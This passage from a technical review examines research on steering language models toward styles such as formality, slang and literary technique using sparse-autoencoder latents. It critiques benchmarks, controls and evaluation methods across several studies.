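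For every steering method that Wu and colleagues tested, a larger steering factor made responses less relevant to the instruction. As the factor increased, the target concept became steadily more prominent in the later layers, but peaked and then declined in the earlier ones. A result at a single strength can therefore overstate or understate how well steering works. Wu and colleagues chose the factor for each concept using five instructions and scored it on five others, which prevents a factor that did well by chance from inflating the result.

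### Gradient descent towards a style

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025), in *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, move a list of latents towards the average for a style instead of amplifying one or two. They treat the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale from remembering to creating, as styles of feedback on C++ code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 3,000 examples.

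The researchers fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, on part of this data. They then trained SAEs on the query vectors in layer 15, which help determine the earlier tokens that attention draws on. Each attention head has its own SAE, which expands 96 numbers into 512 latents. Steering has four steps:

1. For each style $k$, average the latent activations over the training examples to get a prototype $\mu_k$.
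2. Encode the text to be changed as a list of activations $z$, and compute the probability that it belongs to the target style $t$ from its distances to the prototypes:

$$p(t \mid z) = \frac{e^{-\|z-\mu_t\|}}{\sum_k e^{-\|z-\mu_k\|}}$$

3. Repeatedly replace $z$ by $z + \eta\, \nabla_z \log p(t \mid z)$, with the step size $\eta$ set to 0.8.
4. Decode the result into new query vectors and let the remaining layers generate the text.

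Each step moves $z$ towards the target prototype and away from the others, and the steps shrink as the probability approaches 1. Jumping straight to the prototype made the outputs too alike.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas first tested how well the nearest prototype identifies the style of a text. With 300 examples per style, the best accuracy was 43% at layer 15, against 30% at layer 5 and 31% at layer 28. Random guessing would give 17%. The weakest sparsity penalty gave the highest average accuracy at all three layers, which contradicts their statement that a stronger penalty generally separated the styles better.

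In the steering test, Claude judged the level of each output. Steering the query vectors directly tended to produce feedback at a mix of levels, while steering through the SAEs moved more of the feedback to the intended level. Steering through SAEs on the residual stream had no useful effect, and the example output shown is garbled. The results appear as bar charts without exact success rates.

This is modest evidence about style latents. The gradient changes many latents at once, so success doesn't show which ones mattered. Claude wrote the training examples and judged the results, and it may have recognised its own phrasing for each level. Neither evaluation measures whether the feedback stayed correct. The feedback did not stay useful in the one successful output printed beside its original. The original points out that the student wrote "&int" where C++ requires "int&", but the steered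 version says only that the implementation "fails in practical application".

### Sentiment, topic and formality in diffusion models

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, ran a broader test on four diffusion language models. Such a model starts from masked or corrupted tokens and refines all positions together over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. The models were MDLM and SEDD, with 124 million parameters each, LLaDA, with 8 billion, and DREAM, with 7 billion.

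The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams and compared positive with negative film reviews, sports with business news, and formal with informal text. They ranked latents by Cohen's $d$ and steered with the top 20 for each attribute, because lower-ranked latents increasingly responded to other attributes too. For each selected latent $j$, they added

$$\alpha\,(\bar{f}_j^{+} - \bar{f}_j^{-})$$

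to the activation, where the bars denote mean activations on the two sets of texts. Latents that differ more between the sets therefore receive a larger push. The reconstruction error stayed in the vector.

The attributes form at different times. In MDLM, the topic latents reached half of their total rise after 2% of the steps, but the sentiment latents took 23%. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared constant steering with a schedule that steers most strongly while an attribute is forming. A baseline without an SAE added the difference between the mean residual vectors of the two sets.

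The table gives classifier confidence in the target attribute, as a percentage, followed by a language model's fluency rating from 1 to 5. The single-attribute columns average over sentiment, topic and formality, and the multi-attribute column averages over their four combinations.

| Model | Unsteered | One attribute, constant | One attribute, scheduled | Several attributes, scheduled | One attribute, no SAE |
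|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2 / 2.32 | 89.5 / 2.06 | 89.1 / 2.15 | 78.0 / 2.01 | 69.9 / 1.34 |
| SEDD | 33.4 / 2.23 | 97.7 / 2.00 | 89.1 / 2.17 | 88.6 / 2.11 | 97.1 / 2.12 |
| LLaDA | 35.1 / 3.56 | 95.0 / 2.56 | 84.8 / 2.97 | 76.5 / 2.75 | 52.8 / 3.41 |
| DREAM | 30.8 / 3.75 | 99.5 / 2.05 | 98.8 / 2.21 | 95.8 / 1.34 | 95.5 / 2.96 |

Steering through the SAE changed the attributes a great deal in every model, but usually made the text less fluent. The schedule reduced this loss of fluency. On MDLM, it reached the same confidence as constant steering while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 46 to 60 instead of 86. But on DREAM, the baseline without an SAE gave almost the same control and much more fluent text. Steering several attributes in DREAM at once lowered the fluency rating to 1.34, although the researchers' stated rule was to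 accept only settings that kept it at 1.88 or higher, half the unsteered rating. On LLaDA and DREAM, a plain instruction in the prompt preserved fluency better but reached only 64% and 54% confidence for single attributes.

Steering one attribute can also change others. On MDLM, steering shifted non-target attributes by up to 57 percentage points with constant strength and up to 33 with the schedule. Zhou and colleagues point out that some of this is unavoidable, since positive sentiment and formality tend to occur together. It is still a serious problem for a claim about style, because a "formality" latent that also makes text more positive may represent polite reviews rather than formality.

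The formality result has a further weakness. For LLaDA and DREAM, the researchers used film reviews that a classifier had labelled as formal or informal, and they appear to have scored the steered text with the same classifier. The latents could reflect whatever that classifier responds to, such as capital letters and punctuation, whether or not readers would call the steered text informal.

### AxBench and the replies

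These experiments show that steering through an SAE can change style, but whether it does so better than simpler methods is disputed. Wu and colleagues' AxBench, the 500-concept benchmark that Peng and colleagues cite as evidence against using SAEs to detect known concepts, also tests steering. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents and steered two Gemma 2 models while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

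Averaged over two layers in each model, prompting scored 0.894, compared with 0.239 for adding a difference in means and 0.165 for the SAE. Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the labelled latent with the one that best detected the concept in the training examples. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. This is strong evidence that a latent that detects a concept well does not necessarily work well for producing it.

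Arad and colleagues reply that most of the gap comes from choosing the wrong latents. They reran the SAE part of the benchmark on Gemma 2 9B without the latents that had low output scores. The other figures in this table are from Wu and colleagues. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1, also from Wu and colleagues' paper, learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
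|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering helps, especially at layer 20. At layer 31, though, about three quarters of the improvement over the original SAE score occurred without filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this unfiltered gain. They used a Claude model as the judge, while Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model.

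The order of averaging may matter too. Wu and colleagues describe taking the harmonic mean of each response's ratings, whereas Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the responses and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one response contains the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but lacks the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Both responses score zero under the first method, while the second method averages the ratings to 1, 1 and 2 and gives a score of 1.2. Averaging the ratings first can never give a lower score, and it favours methods whose responses fail in different ways.

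The filter also removes concepts that have no good latent, while the other methods are scored on all the concepts. A fair comparison would score every method on the concepts that remain after filtering. If someone wants to steer towards legal prose and the filter rejects the only latent for it, the rejection is a useful warning but provides no way to steer.

Jørgensen and Hansen attribute the problem to the labels. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, based on the share of a post's tokens on which each latent fired, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA's score on several forums, though prompting still scored higher. Filtering by output score helped only a little. These results seem to conflict with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations are a poor guide to steering. One possible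 reason is that frequency over a whole post favours latents for its subject, while Arad and colleagues' input score favours detectors of single words. If so, frequency over a whole text may also help in choosing style latents for steering, but this is untested because the tags are mostly topics such as baseball.

The latents that rank highest individually may not form the best set for steering. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) took the 100 latents with the best activation statistics and replaced the lower half with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets steered better than the original 100, but this alone is weak evidence because the best of 32 noisy trials will often beat a single trial. Adding latents whose decoder directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones also helped, as feature splitting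 would predict. In Llama-2-7B, this raised the success rate for sentiment from 59.7% to 62.7% with one selection method. Steering with a difference in means, without an SAE, reached 45.0% but produced more fluent output, scoring 4.37 against 3.95 on an automatic measure.

### Controls for a steering claim

Showing that a latent produces a style requires comparing it with random latents, steered with vectors of the same length at the same layer. Text damaged by steering is often fragmentary and repetitive, and a formality classifier may score it as informal. If random latents raise the informality score as much as the chosen latent does, the change comes from the damage. For ablation, a control latent should also be active at the same tokens as the chosen latent, as in Liu and Deng's test.

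Fluency needs more than one measure. Perplexity usually rises as text deteriorates, but Zhou and colleagues found that strong steering made LLaDA's output repetitive, which lowered perplexity even as the text got worse. For LLaDA, they used a language model's ratings instead. Reporting fluency and style at every steering strength lets readers compare two methods at the same loss of fluency.

Preserving content matters most when the task is to rewrite a text. A formal version of the message about the late train should still mention Leeds and the request to start dinner. Researchers can list these details before steering and count how many remain in the output. They should also measure other attributes, since steering may make the text longer, more positive or more about law.

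A researcher can also test whether steering changes more than the words the latent promotes. If a casual latent's vocabulary projection lists "gonna" and "lol", the researcher can delete those words from the steered text and count Biber's other markers of involved language, such as questions and private verbs. If these are no more frequent than in unsteered text, the latent inserts slang without changing the register.

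Finally, people should rate a sample without knowing which texts are steered. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the judge's fluency ratings matched the human consensus in 73% of cases, and most disagreements concerned middling texts. Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear bias between steering methods in a small trial with Danish students, but they found that the judge gave a zero to some texts that matched the intended concept. A style is harder to recognise than a concept like baseball, so human ratings matter more here than in most published tests.

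## Informal register across languages

A word with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "slaps", can show whether a latent responds to the slang sense or just to the word. *A Universal Vibe?* uses a dataset of such words to look for latents that represent informal register in English, Hebrew and Russian. It examines whether a multilingual model has one representation of informal language or a separate one for each language.

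### Words with a literal and a slang sense

Native speakers of each language listed words that have both a standard and a slang sense. The researchers then collected human-written sentences containing these words, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each use as slang or literal.

| Language | Target words | Labelled uses | Sources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 130 | 2,835 | subtitles, web text | "sick" (ill, or excellent) |
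| Hebrew | 18 | 4,527 | plays, forums, song lyrics | the word for "fire" (also "awesome") |
| Russian | 15 | 1,259 | VKontakte, Telegram | the word for "gun" (also "banger") |

The researchers checked the labels by hand and found a precision of at least 0.92 in every language, so up to about one label in twelve may be wrong. An appendix gives a larger Hebrew total of 6,559 sentences, 4,366 of them slang. That can't be the set they analysed, because the analysis covers only 5,256 slang tokens in all three languages, and 977 of those are English, which leaves 4,279 for the other two languages combined.

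Because every word occurs in both senses, a latent can't perfectly separate slang from literal uses just by recognising words. It could still separate them partially if some words are slang much more often than others. Suppose one word is slang in 90 of its 100 uses and another in 10 of 100. A latent that fires on every use of the first word would fire on 90% of the slang uses and 10% of the literal ones, without distinguishing the two senses. This risk is greater in Hebrew and Russian than in English, because a few words used mostly in one sense could dominate the Hebrew and Russian data. Requiring a latent to work in all three languages reduces the risk, since a latent for the Russian word for "gun" is unlikely to rank high in English.

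### Finding the shared latents

The search looks only at the target word and has four steps:

1. Gemma-2-9B-IT, the version of Gemma 2 that Google tuned to follow instructions, processes each sentence. The researchers record the residual vector at the target word, at layers 9 and 20.
2. A Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents encodes each vector.
3. For each language and layer, the researchers rank the latents by how much more often they fire on slang uses than on literal ones.
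4. They keep the top 100 for each language and find the latents that appear on all three lists.

If the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, each counts as a separate observation. Hebrew and Russian target words average nearly 1.9 tokens, so words that split into many tokens carry extra weight in those languages. The researchers also tried layer 31, but too few latents there were active enough on the target words.

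| Appears on | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All three lists | 9 | 10 |
| Hebrew and Russian only | 15 | 14 |
| English and Russian only | 11 | 11 |
| Hebrew and English only | 6 | 5 |
| One list only | 209 | 210 |

Most of the latents appear on only one list. The researchers suggest that Hebrew and Russian have more latents in common because both probably make up a smaller share of the training data than English. The extra tokens per word might also contribute, if some of the shared latents respond to pieces of words.

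The counts depend heavily on the cut-off, because a latent ranked 101st in Hebrew doesn't count as shared even if it ranks first in English and Russian. The firing rates of individual latents are more informative. Two latents at layer 20 rank in the top five in all three languages. The table gives the share of slang and literal tokens on which each one fires.

| Latent | English (slang / literal) | Hebrew (slang / literal) | Russian (slang / literal) |
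|---|---|---|---|
| 35440 | 59.9% / 7.8% | 24.0% / 2.8% | 28.7% / 1.3% |
| 93521 | 40.7% / 1.0% | 13.3% / 0.3% | 43.0% / 1.0% |

These are large differences for the same words in different contexts. Word identity does not easily explain a latent that fires on 43% of Russian slang tokens and 1% of literal ones, unless few of the words that activate it ever occur in their literal sense.

### How much overlap chance would produce

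If the three lists were independent random draws from the dictionary, the expected number of latents on all three would be

$$131{,}072 \times \left(\frac{100}{131{,}072}\right)^3 \approx 0.00006$$

A much stricter comparison shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language, ranked the latents again and counted the overlap. Over 10,000 shuffles, the mean overlap was 0.74 and the maximum was 7. The real overlaps of 9 and 10 are higher than in any shuffle, so $p < 10^{-4}$.

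The shuffled overlap is so much higher than 0.00006 because shuffling doesn't give every latent an equal chance of reaching the top 100. A latent that never fires on the target words has a difference of exactly zero under any labels. For a latent that fires on a share $p$ of tokens, the difference between two randomly labelled groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

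The Russian data has 538 slang uses and 721 literal ones. Ignoring how words split into tokens, the difference in firing rate between the two groups after a shuffle has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points for a latent that fires half the time and 0.6 points for one that fires 1% of the time. The top 100 after a shuffle are therefore mostly fairly common latents, many of them common in all three languages. If every list drew its 100 latents from the same pool of $M$ equally likely ones, the expected overlap would be $100^3/M^2$. This equals 0.74 when $M$ is about 1,160, so the lists overlap as much as they would if the dictionary were less than a hundredth of its real size.

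The overlap is 12 to 14 times what chance would produce, rather than more than 100,000 times. About one latent in each shared set could be there by chance.

Like any permutation test, this one doesn't rule out confounds. Shuffling all the labels in a language breaks the link between a word and how often it is slang. Shuffling labels only among uses of the same word would preserve this link and show whether words that are mostly slang or mostly not slang contribute to the overlap.

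### Precision, recall and geometry

The researchers also scored single latents as detectors of slang on pooled tokens from the three languages. They included only latents that fired on at least 5% of slang tokens and at least ten times overall. About 41% of the pooled tokens are slang, so a latent that fired at random would have a precision of about 0.41.

Latent 93521 fires on about 1,260 of the 5,256 slang tokens and only about 44 of the 7,697 literal ones, giving it a precision of 0.966 and a recall of 0.240. Latent 35440 has a precision of 0.849. One latent at each layer fires on more than 85% of slang tokens but also on many literal ones. The researchers conclude that no single latent represents slang and that the signal is spread over several partly overlapping latents. F1 would be misleading here, because labelling every token as slang gives an F1 of 0.58, while latent 93521 scores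 only 0.38.

They then measured whether the shared latents have similar decoder directions. At layer 9, the average cosine similarity between two shared latents was 0.065, which is 4.3 times the average size of the similarity between a shared latent and a random one. At layer 20, it was 0.152, or 7.8 times the baseline for that layer. The researchers describe the shared latents as a coherent "informal register subspace" that becomes more concentrated in the deeper layer.

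The ratios are stable across random samples, but the similarities are small. A cosine of 0.152 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, so two typical shared latents are close to perpendicular. The average of ten such directions has a cosine of about 0.49 with each of them, compared with 0.32 if they were exactly perpendicular. The shared latents therefore have a modest common component, which is useful for steering.

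Random latents are a weak comparison because most of them are unrelated to the target words. Latents that respond to similar words often have similar decoder directions, especially after feature splitting. A stronger comparison would use latents that are equally active on the target words but do not respond more strongly to slang, or sets of latents chosen for another contrast, such as praise versus complaint.

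### Steering in nine languages

To test whether the shared latents affect what the model writes, the researchers averaged the latents' decoder directions, scaled the average to length 1 and added it to the residual stream at every generated token. They used six strengths from −150 to 100, with positive values expected to make the text less formal. The model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "The presentation was", at each strength. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1.

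Besides the three source languages, the researchers tested German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic. The model had seen these languages in training, but the researchers had not used them to choose the latents. They count the six languages as six families, although German and Hindi are both Indo-European, from different branches, and Amharic is related to Hebrew.

Formality fell in every language as the strength increased, but two versions of the paper give different figures for layer 20. In the earlier version, the correlation between strength and formality ranges from −0.35 in Georgian to −0.75 in Japanese. In the version accepted for EMNLP 2026, the correlations range from −0.33 to −0.51, and average formality falls from 0.548 to 0.245 over the range of strengths.

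Correlations of this size mean that steering strength accounts for 11% to 26% of the variation in formality. The share is this low partly because five of the 20 prompts are already informal, such as "Yo, that party was", and differences between prompts lower the correlation even if steering shifts every completion. The fall in average formality, about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, is a better measure of the size of the effect.

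Random latents had no such effect. In the accepted version, the researchers made five steering vectors from ten random latents each and tested them in English and German at strengths of −150, 0 and 150. The average correlation was 0.006 in English and −0.060 in German, compared with −0.791 and −0.743 for the shared latents. English formality stayed between 0.42 and 0.44 with random latents but fell from 0.615 to 0.165 with the shared ones. Subtracting the shared latents also made neutral text more formal, which would be unlikely if they merely inserted slang words.

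The researchers also use this comparison to argue that the judge wasn't mistaking damaged text for informal text. This is weak evidence because they report that the random vectors left the text coherent, so the judge had no damaged text to misjudge in that condition. A strength of 150, by contrast, is outside the range they consider safe for the slang vector. Their perplexity measurements are more relevant. Median perplexity under separate language models stayed stable from −150 to 100 in all nine languages, although this doesn't rule out repetitive text.

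About 10% of completions switched to another language, nearly always English, and switching was more common in the informal direction. This could exaggerate the effect, because a Thai sentence that turns into English slang would count as informal Thai. But switching is unlikely to explain most of the change. Even if 20% of completions had switched and all of them had scored 0, average formality would have fallen by only about 0.11 from 0.548.

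The researchers also tested steering each language with latents shared by the other two. To steer English, for example, they used latents in the top 20 for both Hebrew and Russian but not for English. At layer 20, the correlations were −0.724 for English, −0.768 for Hebrew and −0.770 for Russian, which are stronger than those for the latents shared by all three languages in either version of the paper. The shared set is therefore not unusually effective. The test could still include latents ranked 21st to 100th in the third language, so these latents may still be related to slang in the language they steer.

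### Register, praise or youth culture

Keeping the word constant controls for vocabulary, but the sense of the word changes along with the register. In "That movie was straight fire", the word expresses approval, while a fire in London is an event. A latent that represents praise could separate the two even if it doesn't respond to informal language. Separating these explanations would require a crossed design:

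| | Slang | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | That film was fire. | That film was superb. |
| No praise | I need some bread to pay the rent. | I need some money to pay the rent. |

A latent for informal register should activate in the left column, and a latent for praise should activate in the top row. "Superb" and "money" are different words from "fire" and "bread", so this design controls for vocabulary less tightly than the original dataset and would complement it rather than replace it.

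Vocabulary projections suggest that the latents reflect meaning as well as register. Latent 93521 promotes "vibes", "dope", "coolest" and "awesome", most of which are casual and approving. Latent 88782, which ranks in the top ten for English and Russian, promotes "terrific" and "gorgeous" as well as "awesome", so it may represent enthusiasm more than slang. Latent 35440 promotes "dudes" and "homie", but also "rappers" and "streetwear", which are standard words for subjects associated with youth culture.

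The steering test doesn't settle this, because nearly all of its prompts invite an opinion. If a vector makes the model more enthusiastic, "The coffee from that shop tastes" might continue with "amazing!" instead of a neutral description, and a judge could reasonably rate that as less formal. Measuring sentiment along with formality, and adding prompts that don't invite an opinion, such as the start of a set of directions, would help separate the two effects.

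The researchers acknowledge that slang, a changing vocabulary that marks group membership, is narrower than informal register, which also affects sentence structure. They reply that latents found at single slang words change the formality of whole completions, including in languages not used in the search. They also report that steered text often contains slang that exists only in the target language, which translating English slang would not produce. This is good evidence that the latents do more than promote a fixed list of English words. However, the researchers do not say how often this happened, and native slang in the output doesn't show that the grammar also became more informal. Counting Biber's grammatical markers in the steered text would test that.

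The formality scores are uncertain. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.62 over 120 completions, 30 in each of four languages. The correlation was 0.77 for English and 0.80 for German, but 0.47 for Hebrew and 0.37 for Russian. With only 30 completions, the 95% interval for Russian runs from about 0.01 to 0.64. Nobody checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings in the other five languages.

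The researchers reply that people also disagree about formality. Two human raters agreed at 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Hebrew, and published figures are around 0.5 to 0.7. The judge agrees with people less than people agree with each other in both languages, but the argument has some merit. Random errors by the judge would normally make the steering effect look smaller, and the judge's average scores were within 0.10 of the human averages. A judge that scored enthusiasm as informality would be a greater problem, because its errors would increase with the steering strength. Rewording the judge's instructions changed 89% of the scores by less than 0.20, but different wordings could share the same bias.

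The shared latents promote mostly English tokens, as do latents from the Hebrew and Russian lists. A latent that ranks first for Hebrew at layer 20 promotes "stuff", "stupid", "crazy" and "gonna". The researchers attribute this to the model's output matrix rather than to the latents, but they accept that the latents may work as a hub anchored in English. On this reading, the model relates informal Hebrew or Thai to a representation built mainly from informal English. Steering could then transfer to many languages even if the representation suits some better than others.

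All of these results come from one model. Neuronpedia lists a latent in the larger and newer Gemma 3 27B with an automated label for casual, upbeat slang and an informal, promotional style. This suggests that similar latents exist elsewhere in the Gemma family, but the label doesn't indicate whether the latent works across languages. The researchers leave open whether the result holds for other architectures and sizes.

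### Latents specific to one language

Latents that work in several languages are not unusual. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that languages often share latents for abstract grammatical concepts. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* analyzes a model built for more than 70 languages and classes about 76% of the 16,384 latents at one layer as universal and only 1.4% as specific to one language. Language identity is therefore a useful contrast with slang, because languages cannot share latents for it.

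In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) searched for latents that represent language identity in Llama 3.1 8B. They took 100 sentences in a language and kept the latents that were active in every one. Many of these respond to punctuation, spaces or other things found in any text, so the researchers also passed sequences of random tokens through the model and removed the latents that were always active on those. This eliminated nearly all the candidates, usually leaving fewer than five per language.

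In Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, the strongest remaining latent was active almost only in its own language. When Wong and colleagues removed everything along the directions of a language's top two latents at a layer, the model got worse at predicting text in that language but hardly changed on others. In English, however, the strongest remaining latent was barely active, and removing the English latents had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with the model's general concepts, which fits the slang latents' leaning toward English.

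Language identity thus seems to depend on far fewer latents than slang does, but the counts come from different rules. LangFIR keeps only latents that are active in every sentence, while the slang study always keeps 100 latents per language. Even latent 35440 would fail LangFIR's rule, since it fires on only 60% of English slang tokens. The properties also differ, because a Polish sentence is Polish throughout, while a casual sentence may contain only one slang word.

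Wong and colleagues propose extending their method to concepts other than language. Filtering with random tokens would work poorly for informal English because it would keep latents for English grammar. Filtering with formal English on the same topics would remove those too, leaving latents that are consistently active in casual text and inactive in formal text.

How widely languages share the slang latents may also depend on the layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* examined 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B, with SAEs trained on the outputs of the feed-forward layers. It identified 540 latents that were each specific to one language, mostly in the middle and late layers, while latents shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Layers 9 and 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT are both in the first half of its 42 layers,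 where this pattern suggests more sharing. Informal register could be more language-specific in later layers, closer to the model's output.

The same study describes two latents in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B that seem to be specific to English styles. The automated label for latent 67343 describes conversational and narrative fragments, and its examples include transcribed speech with "yeah", "uh" and "y'all". The label for latent 5889 describes formal or factual writing, with examples from government reports. However, the study kept only latents active in at least 98% of the examples for a language. Both latents must therefore fire somewhere in nearly every English text in the sample, whatever its style, and the labels probably describe only where they fire most strongly. Tests of these latents should compare how strongly they fire rather than whether they fire.

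## Fiction, literary technique and character voice

Fiction is a good place to look for style latents because writers have names for techniques that change how a passage reads without changing what happens in it. The best known is "show, don't tell", the workshop rule that writers should convey an emotion through actions and physical detail instead of naming it. Defamiliarisation means describing an ordinary thing as if the narrator had never seen one. In free indirect discourse, third-person narration takes on a character's thoughts and phrasing without a verb like "thought" to mark the change. The table gives an invented example of each.

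| Technique | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | Ruth was furious with him. | Ruth set his plate down so hard that it cracked. |
| Defamiliarisation | He lit a cigarette. | He set fire to a small paper tube and breathed in the smoke. |
| Free indirect discourse | She thought that he would be late again. | He would be late again. Of course he would. |

Presa and de Oliveira searched for latents for these techniques in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They claim to have found a latent for showing in each model and one for defamiliarisation in Llama, but none for free indirect discourse.

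### Showing instead of telling

Presa and de Oliveira wrote prompts for 60 scenes and had Llama and Gemma each write 80 tokens of every scene under each of three instructions. The first let the model narrate freely. The second also told it to avoid clichés. The third told it to convey emotion through bodily reactions and sensory imagery, without ever naming the emotion. They then compared each latent's activation under the first and third instructions. In each model, one latent rose more than any other without also standing out under the cliché instruction: latent 32213 at layer 15 of Llama and latent 15097 at layer 20 of Gemma.

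The cliché condition is a control that helps to rule out latents that respond to any extra instruction about style, but it doesn't rule out latents that respond to the content of the showing instruction, which mentions bodies, senses and emotions. The instruction stays in the context while the model writes, so it can affect the activations at every later token. Running the finished passages through the model without the instruction would show whether the latents respond to the prose itself.

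The models under study also generated the prose. Presa and de Oliveira warn that such texts are circular evidence, because the model's tendencies then determine what a technique looks like. They avoided this in their other test sets by writing the texts themselves, but here they wrote only the prompts.

Their main evidence comes from steering. They asked both models for a scene in which two people break up over dinner, and for each model they print one passage steered with the showing latent and one without it.

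Llama's unsteered passage describes the couple's faces as "etched with the weight of uncertainty". Its steered passage mentions damp air on the windows, streetlamps and a corner table, which Presa and de Oliveira cite as sensory detail replacing abstraction. The steered passage is more atmospheric, but it still names a mood ("a melancholy veil") and tells the reader how the couple feel ("the shadows of their hearts weighed heavy").

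Gemma's steered passage is a much better example of showing. It opens with the clink of silverware and the hiss of steam, and a man pushes away his plate without eating. However, the unsteered passage also shows rather than tells. It describes candlelight, a woman stirring her pasta and the clatter of a fork, and names no emotion. The clearest difference is that the unsteered passage is ornate, with sauce like "a pool of blood", while the steered one is plain.

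Presa and de Oliveira give no counts for this effect, and the judge prompts in their appendix all concern emotions, not whether a passage shows or tells. In another experiment, they steered both models towards various emotions and counted emotion words in the output, which Llama used 1.89 times as often per token as Gemma. Repeating this count on many scenes generated with the showing latent, with random latents and without steering would test whether the latent reduces telling. Human readers could then rate how much physical detail each scene contains.

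The only scores relevant to latent 32213 come from an attempt to make Llama express adoration by steering with several latents at once. Five judges read three outputs, giving 15 votes on each emotion. Adoration received 12 votes both with and without latent 32213, while joy received 3 with it and 8 without it. The latent may therefore change the tone of the writing, but a single output could account for the entire five-vote difference.

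The model's behaviour at high steering strengths also raises doubts about the label. Presa and de Oliveira used a strength of 4.5 in Llama and report that the effect grew steadily with strength. They take this as a sign that the latent controls a continuous scale from telling to showing. At 7.5, though, the model drifted into academic prose with citations, which is far from showing. The latent may represent something broader, such as polished literary writing, which would also fit the bodily and literary language it produces when someone asks Llama about itself.

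### How a random latent passed for confusion

Most of the paper is about latents for emotions, which Presa and de Oliveira check in three stages:

1. They use vocabulary projection to find the 25 tokens that a latent promotes most.
2. A language model rates from 1 to 10 how well those tokens fit the target emotion.
3. They steer with the best candidates, and five other judgments per output, one from each of five language models, decide which of twelve emotions the scene expresses. An output counts for an emotion if at least three judges choose it. The latent passes if the target emotion wins at least four of seven outputs and no other emotion wins two.

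The third stage is necessary because the first two can mislead. One latent in Llama promotes words such as "comedy" and "comedian" and received a perfect rating, but the judges read two of its three steered outputs as expressing embarrassment. Another promotes vaguer words, such as "atmospheric" and "feeling", and was rated lower, at 7, but all three of its outputs expressed awe.

The third stage can mislead too. Presa and de Oliveira steered with random latents as a control. One of these latents made the text incoherent, and the judges labelled six of its seven outputs "confusion", which meets the paper's own standard for a confusion latent. The judges had to pick one of the twelve emotions, with no option for incoherent text, so they picked the closest word.

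One Llama latent produced aesthetic appreciation in all three outputs at a strength of 8 and confusion in all three at a strength of 14. Presa and de Oliveira suggest that the two emotions lie close together in the model's activations, but text that breaks down at the higher strength would give the same scores.

A judge who has to choose between showing and telling could easily mistake damaged text for showing, because it has few emotion words. Tests of formality carry the same risk. Judges therefore need the option to label text incoherent. Presa and de Oliveira used two random latents per test and say that a panel of 50 would give a proper baseline.

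### Defamiliarisation and free indirect discourse

For these two techniques, Presa and de Oliveira wrote 12 minimal pairs each. Both versions in a pair avoid emotion words, so a latent that only detects emotional vocabulary should not separate them. This design is better than the one used for showing because people wrote both versions and no instruction remains in the context.

The pairs led to latent 14860 in Llama as a candidate for defamiliarisation. Steering with it scored 7 out of 10 for producing that technique rather than free indirect discourse. Presa and de Oliveira don't explain how they scored the ten cases. If each was a choice between two techniques, guessing would score at least 7 about 17% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. They report no matching latent in Gemma.

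No candidate latent for free indirect discourse worked, and several produced defamiliarised prose instead. Presa and de Oliveira suggest that the technique is structural, since it is marked by sentence fragments and the absence of verbs like "thought" and "felt". The technique also borrows the phrasing of a particular character, so it sounds different in every story. A latent for it would have to detect when the narration starts to resemble a character's way of speaking, which no fixed set of words would reveal.

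Twelve pairs are too few to settle either question. If a latent is unrelated to the technique but its activation differs between the two versions of every pair, it has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being more active in the version with the technique all 12 times. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, up to 32 would do this by chance on average. A real latent for free indirect discourse that responds in only nine or ten pairs could rank below all of them.

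### Theme in a model trained on novels

Another way to study fiction is to train a model only on fiction. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small eight-layer model on 37 novels (7.6 million tokens) by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. They then trained a TopK SAE with 2,688 to 4,480 latents on each layer and looked for latents that respond to eleven social categories: female, male, family, marriage, wealth, emotion, love, scandal, duty, class and society.

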